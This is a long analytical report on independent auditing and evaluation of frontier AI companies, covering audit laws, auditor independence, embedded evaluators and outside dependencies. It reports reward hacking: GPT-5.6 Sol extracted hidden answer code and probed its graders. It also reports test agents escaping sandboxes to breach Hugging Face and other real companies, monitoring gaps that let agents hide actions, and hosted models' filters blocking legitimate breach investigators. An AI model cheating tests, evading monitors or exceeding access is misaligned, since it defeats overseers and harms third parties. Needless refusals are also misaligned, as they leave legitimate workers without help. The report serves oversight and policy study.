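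General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT don't need a notified body. Their developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice. Kahn reports that signatories whose models could pose "systemic risks" must give external evaluators free access for testing. The code also asks these developers to have qualified independent evaluators test such models. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer started looking early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search.

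The code excuses developers who can't find an evaluator. They must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but they make that decision themselves. The exception is realistic, given how few people do this work, and without it a shortage of evaluators could hold up a harmless model for months. But it also means that developers lose little if the shortage continues. Having to wait for an evaluator would give them a reason to pay for training some.

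### The new American rules

Recent US state laws have dealt with the demand for AI audits and the supply of auditors separately. In July 2026 Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have an independent auditor check each year whether they followed their own safety plans. California signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would both require audits and regulate auditors.

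| Measure | Who needs an audit | Who may carry it out | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | The largest AI developers, every year | Anyone with demonstrated competence and access to frontier safety expertise, and no shared financial interest with the developer | 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors on a state register, for audits of compliance with state law | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
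| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors that apply for a higher, state-approved status | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers every year; very large ones under continuing assessment | Independent auditors for large developers; federally licensed organisations for very large ones | Not yet law |

Illinois may have created demand for people who can't yet prove that they are qualified. The state has no licence, register or disciplinary board for AI auditors, as James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times. They argue that accounting firms know how to audit an organisation and can hire technical experts, but will struggle to build that expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards and keeps the auditor independent. Evaluation groups have the expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have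 research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis say the law forbids such relationships, but by their own description it forbids a shared financial interest, which a research partnership need not involve. They founded an AI assurance company, so they would compete with these groups for the work.

The number of audits in Illinois should be manageable. If the law covered six developers, it would require six audits a year, compared with the 19 completed in the first European round. Checking whether a company followed its own plan also takes less work than running a full set of dangerous-capability tests. There will probably be enough auditors to sign the reports, but it may be hard to find ones who can tell whether a safety test was any good.

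California has started by setting rules for the auditors. Under AB 1405, auditors may not examine their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must describe the limits of each audit in the report and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a higher tier called independent verification organisations, which must show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. According to Mondaq, developers' only incentive to use them is that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by the model.

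Executive Order N-9-26, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The auditor register must now open in 2027, although Mondaq gives the date as both 1 May and 1 December. The order also set up a group of experts to consider whether evaluators should work inside frontier companies and whether outside verifiers should check the companies' safety frameworks. Their recommendations are due by 16 November 2026 and could make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the experts will also advise on what counts as an adequate audit, which New York never properly settled.

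The FRONTIER Act would address a weakness of the European platform audits, where companies largely set the standard for their own audit. Auditors of large developers would check only whether the company follows its published framework. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. This account comes from Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter that supports a federal law but has concerns about this bill.

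The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether there are enough assessors, how hard it is to become one and how independent they are. No other measure in the table is known to include such a check. Amuse on X objects that a report on a concentrated market comes too late, and proposes publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Publishing waiting times would be especially useful because they would show a shortage sooner than a yearly report can. Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that outside audits are enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

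### Whether a mandate creates a profession

Supporters of mandatory audits respond to worries about a shortage of auditors by arguing that professions tend to appear after there is demand for them. The Malackowskis give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products that were burning down buildings. They also point to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which led to a profession of financial auditors with rules on independence and methods. Brundage similarly cites the independent laboratories that test vacuum cleaner batteries, and expects existing auditing and testing firms or start-ups to take on the work.

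The records from New York and Europe show that, within about a year and a half of each law taking effect, there were enough firms to carry out the audits that companies asked for. This supports the part of the argument about the number of auditors, but it doesn't show that they audited well. Auditors using a random number function or a client's own definitions can meet a legal requirement without adding much protection.

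In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competition will make auditors worse. He criticizes a proposal from the non-profit Fathom that resembles California's higher tier. Developers would choose and pay a government-licensed verifier and gain some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that takes longer or finds more faults than its rivals will lose customers. If it misses a danger, the harm may come years later, and most of it will fall on people other than the verifier and its client.

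Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could take a package to another agency if they didn't like the rating. The government certified the agencies too, but they still gave many risky packages the highest grade. Fathom would let the government withdraw a bad verifier's licence, but Scholl notes that governments have been reluctant to close large accounting firms because so few are left.

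Both sides cite real precedents, which differ largely in who suffers from a bad inspection. Insurers paid for fires caused by faulty wiring, so they wanted strict tests, as did home buyers. Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the risk falls on other people. Insurers might again push for strictness. Kahn reports that a specialist AI insurer has donated to Brundage's institute and that insurers could make audits a condition of cover. This would probably work better for ordinary business losses than for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

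The European audits only partly fit Scholl's prediction. Auditors chosen and paid by their clients still gave 19 negative opinions in the second round. But they were most cautious about systemic risk and matters under investigation, where a harsh conclusion could hurt the client most. Evaluators of AI models feel similar pressure. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that some had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

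An obvious remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Scholl considers assigning verifiers to companies at random but objects that this would remove the competition meant to make them improve their methods. That is a real drawback, though auditors could still compete to qualify for the pool, and the body running it could drop those who do poor work.

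Wright and colleagues note that researchers have caught outside pollution auditors reporting false data. Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

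The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment would be enough by itself. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than an assessment of an AI company's safety policy. Two honest auditors may disagree about such a policy, so a regulator would need an agreed standard to tell a lenient auditor from one who had reached a different judgement.

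## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. No law yet required this, whereas New York employers and European platforms hired auditors because a law required it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

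Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. It might, for example, start running without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo says final testing could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't check what it did earlier.

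### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

The six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, Reuters reports. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

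Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts of their reports. The top tier, which METR's team has, combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to the middle tier's. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic could therefore stop SecureBio from publishing an unwelcome finding, but it has given up that right with METR.

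OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed terms are those for Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how models behave.

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. They can question versions of a model saved partway through training, and read training results along with the model's written reasoning where OpenAI has kept it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual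 property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish its requests and what it received.

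METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities within agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second project to test OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first project would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

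The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may be useful, but it mainly gives OpenAI expertise rather than providing an outside check on its claims.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

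The other four signatories of the Accord are Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had earlier let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for a joint report on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside an AI company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved what non-public evidence it could use. This outside review was substantial, but METR had less access than it now has at Anthropic. As Anthropic describes the Accord's pledge, a company could fulfil it by working with evaluators who never enter its offices.

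### What evaluators may publish

A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's published report. The terms of this right have improved for evaluators within a few months.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the new arrangements, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

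METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, then tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. If such a summary lists few faults, readers can't tell whether the system has few or the company removed some from the text.

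The November agreements let Apollo and Transluce say when redactions affect their conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further, because Anthropic can redact only narrowly defined categories and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported that both companies sought considerable control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

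One way OpenAI can still keep important findings from the public is by declining to confirm them. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to report anything staff know that nobody wrote down.

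Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedding is supposed to matter most for these models, since outsiders can at least test released models themselves. The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so someone above the company's managers will see those results and can act on them. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, and nobody outside will know whether it should have acted.

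*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own safety policy, because publishing that would not help an attacker. In October, METR asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to be open about limits on access.

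### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's most detailed published work at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes from a separate project that began well before the company's new programme. It examines how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. If AI does more of the work of building its successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

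The equivalent of about two and a half METR employees worked full-time at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data included unreleased models' scores, which nobody outside the company could have obtained.

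News reports said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower. It concerns how quickly Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

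That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. So the evidence supports an acceleration, but "twice as fast" is only a central guess.

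METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls and deserves little weight by itself. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

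Readers can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this project and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same material differently.

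The redactions are most damaging to METR's finding on bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a serious one, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress from accelerating further. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take METR's word for it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

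The second reason is a good one, since a recipe for faster AI research shouldn't be public just because an evaluator found it informative. But both reasons apply to the same information, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a given redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and this made commercial secrets especially valuable. A government body or a second evaluator could read the full version and say whether it supports the conclusions. Readers would then have two independent judgements, and the details would stay secret.

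Even with the redactions, METR published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In May, it said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, a criticism it could make only because it had seen the private version and other internal data.

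### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far less time. OpenAI at first let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit work there for only two days. It then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

The three investigators spent at most 18 person-days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

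With more days, the three could have checked more of the agents' work themselves. But Greenblatt also said there are no good methods for understanding what AI agents are doing when many work together, as they did in the attack. Without good methods, people can read transcripts for months and still disagree about why the agents acted as they did.

### When the measuring tools run out

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of a limit that more staff or access would not quickly remove. METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

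GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
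|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

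Ten more evaluators running the same tests would get much the same three answers. METR needs longer tasks that a model can't cheat on, and people have to design those tasks and measure how long an expert takes to do them. Good tests are therefore scarce partly because too few people build them. But hiring more people can't fix this in time for the next release if a new set of tasks takes months to build and check.

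METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The assessment at Anthropic likewise used Anthropic's own version of a capability index. Evaluators depend more on the company's measurements when their own tests stop working. Embedded evaluators can at least check how the company produced those measurements, which evaluators who only receive the scores can't do.

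Evaluators face a similar problem when they look for misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because a company that notices these faults might notice worse ones too. But a later model that seems better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether it has, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

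### How much a few people can check

Evaluators have done little work inside these companies so far. The table converts staff and time into person-months, assuming 21 working days a month and full-time work throughout.

| Work | People | Time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | 3 | 6 days on site | 0.9 |
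| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 1.4 |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic | 2.5 | 11 weeks | 6.5 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI (planned) | 6 | 4 months | 24 |
| METR's team at Anthropic, if it stays a year | 6 | 12 months | 72 |

Only METR's team at Anthropic would reach Stein and colleagues' range of 40 to 400 person-months for each major model, and only if Anthropic released no more than one major model in the year. The team also has to examine incidents and company practices.

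Very small teams can still find serious faults. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The pair at OpenAI found several more, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the faults affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

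Finding faults takes much less work than showing that few remain. If two people find several faults in three weeks, the company should fix them, but nobody can conclude that a fourth week would turn up nothing. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring during the test, so the findings describe a system that was already changing.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar criticism of the arrangement at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving whole areas unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having no access, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, is much more positive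 and hopes other frontier companies will do the same.

Krell's objection holds if an audit has to cover the whole company. It is weaker if the six can choose what to examine and say what they left out. Staff who don't know which decision or training run the evaluators will look at next have a reason to handle all of them properly. This works only if the evaluators choose for themselves, which is easier with METR's access at Anthropic than under agreements that specify the models and questions in advance.

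### The binding constraint

If all six signatories of the Accord hosted teams as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators in total. That is possible, though it is a noticeable share of a field of perhaps a few hundred people. Staffing would become much harder if each company wanted a team of 50, or if every major model needed several hundred person-months of work.

Money also doesn't seem to be the main shortage at the moment, at least for commercial evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their third assurance level, which is meant to detect deception, at several million dollars a year. At $5 million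 each, $400 million would pay for 80 such audits a year, far more than the number of frontier companies. But the two firms may spend much of the money on software or on work for ordinary business customers.

METR can't draw on that money because it takes no payment from AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations, and on public institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The new commercial spending could also make it harder for METR to hire, since Accenture will presumably want many of the same people.

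In most of these cases, evaluators were limited mainly by what the company permitted. METR had enough staff to read the evidence on AI research at Anthropic, but it could not publish most of the evidence that mattered. Transluce can send people to OpenAI for six weeks, but OpenAI decides which models they see. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were short of time, but they could spend more time on site only when OpenAI invited them back.

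Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, because wider access would not have made METR's tasks harder to cheat on. If companies did grant wider access, the shortage of evaluators would soon matter, because six evaluators with access to everything would have far more to read than six with access to one training run. A company can change its permissions in a day, but training evaluators and building tests takes months or years, so it makes sense to start training people before access improves.

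### The dispute over independence

Critics of OpenAI's programme object most strongly to the company's control over who the evaluators are and whom they can talk to. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff helps evaluators discover what they have missed.

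OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request formal statements about things they learn informally. Transluce says OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because companies fear that evaluators might pass secrets to a rival. But an employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to ask management for permission first. Private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, would help more than a longer list of approved names.

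Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what its assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but its criticism agrees with Transluce's account of its own access. However, the magazine lists the grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo without mentioning OpenAI's promise not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise has some value, although Apollo would find it hard to prove a breach without seeing the withheld information.

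The evaluators' financial ties to the companies vary widely. Transluce and METR take no payment from them, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. This support has value to an organisation that needs a lot of computing power, though it doesn't fund salaries. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

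Accenture's position is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's own view that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, because Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says pooled or government funding would be better. A large consultancy can afford to lose one client more easily than a small non-profit can, but a contract that could be worth a great deal over five years still gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

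The need for access may put more pressure on evaluators than money does. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to make its agreements, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can usually decline to renew their access. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, so it may well be writing its report while still negotiating the fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce may report candidly anyway, but readers can't tell how the negotiations affect its wording.

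METR's history with Anthropic is evidence that a critical evaluator can keep its access. After METR said in May that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, Anthropic gave METR deep access to internal data in August and employee-like access in October. X, by contrast, replaced its critical auditor after one round. But Anthropic is only one company, and its chief executive had publicly named METR as a suitable evaluator, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing.

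Some critics of private auditing think only state regulation is adequate. Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Those examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their conclusions. METR's six evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation, and the comparison would fully hold only if they had a legal right to be there.

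## Safeguards that rely on outside services and systems

Even evaluators with a legal right to be inside an AI company would depend on systems run by others, such as a contractor's test environment or a supplier's software. Safeguards for individual users can also depend on outsiders. When a chatbot refers a suicidal user to a crisis line, the referral needs a filter that flags the conversation, a directory that supplies the right number, a phone network, and a crisis centre with someone free to answer.

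If each of these four services is available 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all four are available only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). Each supplier could truthfully report good service while nearly one user in five failed to get through. With ten such services, all would be available about 60 per cent of the time.

A backup helps a lot if it fails independently of the service it replaces. If every service has a backup that is also available 95 per cent of the time, a service and its backup are both down only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the whole chain works about 99 per cent of the time. Backing up just one of the four services raises the chain's availability from 81 per cent to about 86 per cent.

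These figures measure only whether a service is running. A running service can still lose cases, as happened in 2020 when a spreadsheet limit kept some cases from reaching England's contact tracers.

### When services share a supplier

Suppose a service and its backup use the same cloud provider. Each is down 5 per cent of the time, and the provider's outages account for 2 of those 5 points. Both are down at once about 2.1 per cent of the time, more than eight times as often as if their failures were independent. If the provider caused all the failures, the backup would not reduce downtime.

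A safeguard that needs several services can be more available when they share a supplier, because their outages coincide. If four required services each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, all four work at once only 81 per cent of the time. If they fail only when their common supplier fails, that figure is 95 per cent. But a shared supplier also means that more can fail at once. For example, four AI companies might use outside testers that each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault in their set-up. With four separate testers whose faults are independent, there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one company is affected, but only a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. With one shared tester, both chances are 5 per cent. The average number of companies affected is the same in both cases.

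In July 2026, after a break-in, staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, tried to analyse the attacker's activity with commercial AI models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Another hosted model would probably have been a poor backup, since its filters might well have blocked the same material.

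### One contractor and four AI companies

Something similar to the shared-tester example happened in 2026. Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm, has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The firm ran tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. Irregular meant to keep the tests off the internet but left a connection open, and models from all four companies got into real organisations' systems.

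On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. In the most serious, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

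Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which is rare enough for a random sample to miss. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Testing the machines for internet access before the evaluation began would have taken far less effort than reading transcripts, and would have been much more likely to work.

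Meta learned of its incident from Irregular and confirmed it in early August. CTV News reports that Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google's three incidents happened in May, and Irregular told Google about them at the end of July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google says it detected them in July. Both accounts may be true, and either way detection took about two months.

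The public learned of Google's incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it saw no need to disclose them because the model did no harm and stopped once it identified the companies as real, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told all four companies in late July. Because they disclosed separately, outsiders took seven weeks to learn the extent of the contractor's mistake.

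Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. He says the fix was simple and took less than a day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. This is only mildly reassuring, because finding the fault took months. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Anthropic also describes a misunderstanding, and it had told the model in its instructions that there was no internet access. When two organisations share responsibility for a check, each can easily assume that the other has done it.

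Lahav's mention of time pressure suggests that a shortage of evaluators can cause mistakes as well as queues. But he didn't say that Irregular had too few staff, and a large team can also miss a wrong setting.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach in its own environment, without an outside tester. But the environment depended on another company's software, which OpenAI hosted to give its agents approved software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that software and used it to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for answers to their test.

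Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own test.

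OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop it. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an evaluation, but the staff on call let it continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, as OpenAI's technical report describes.

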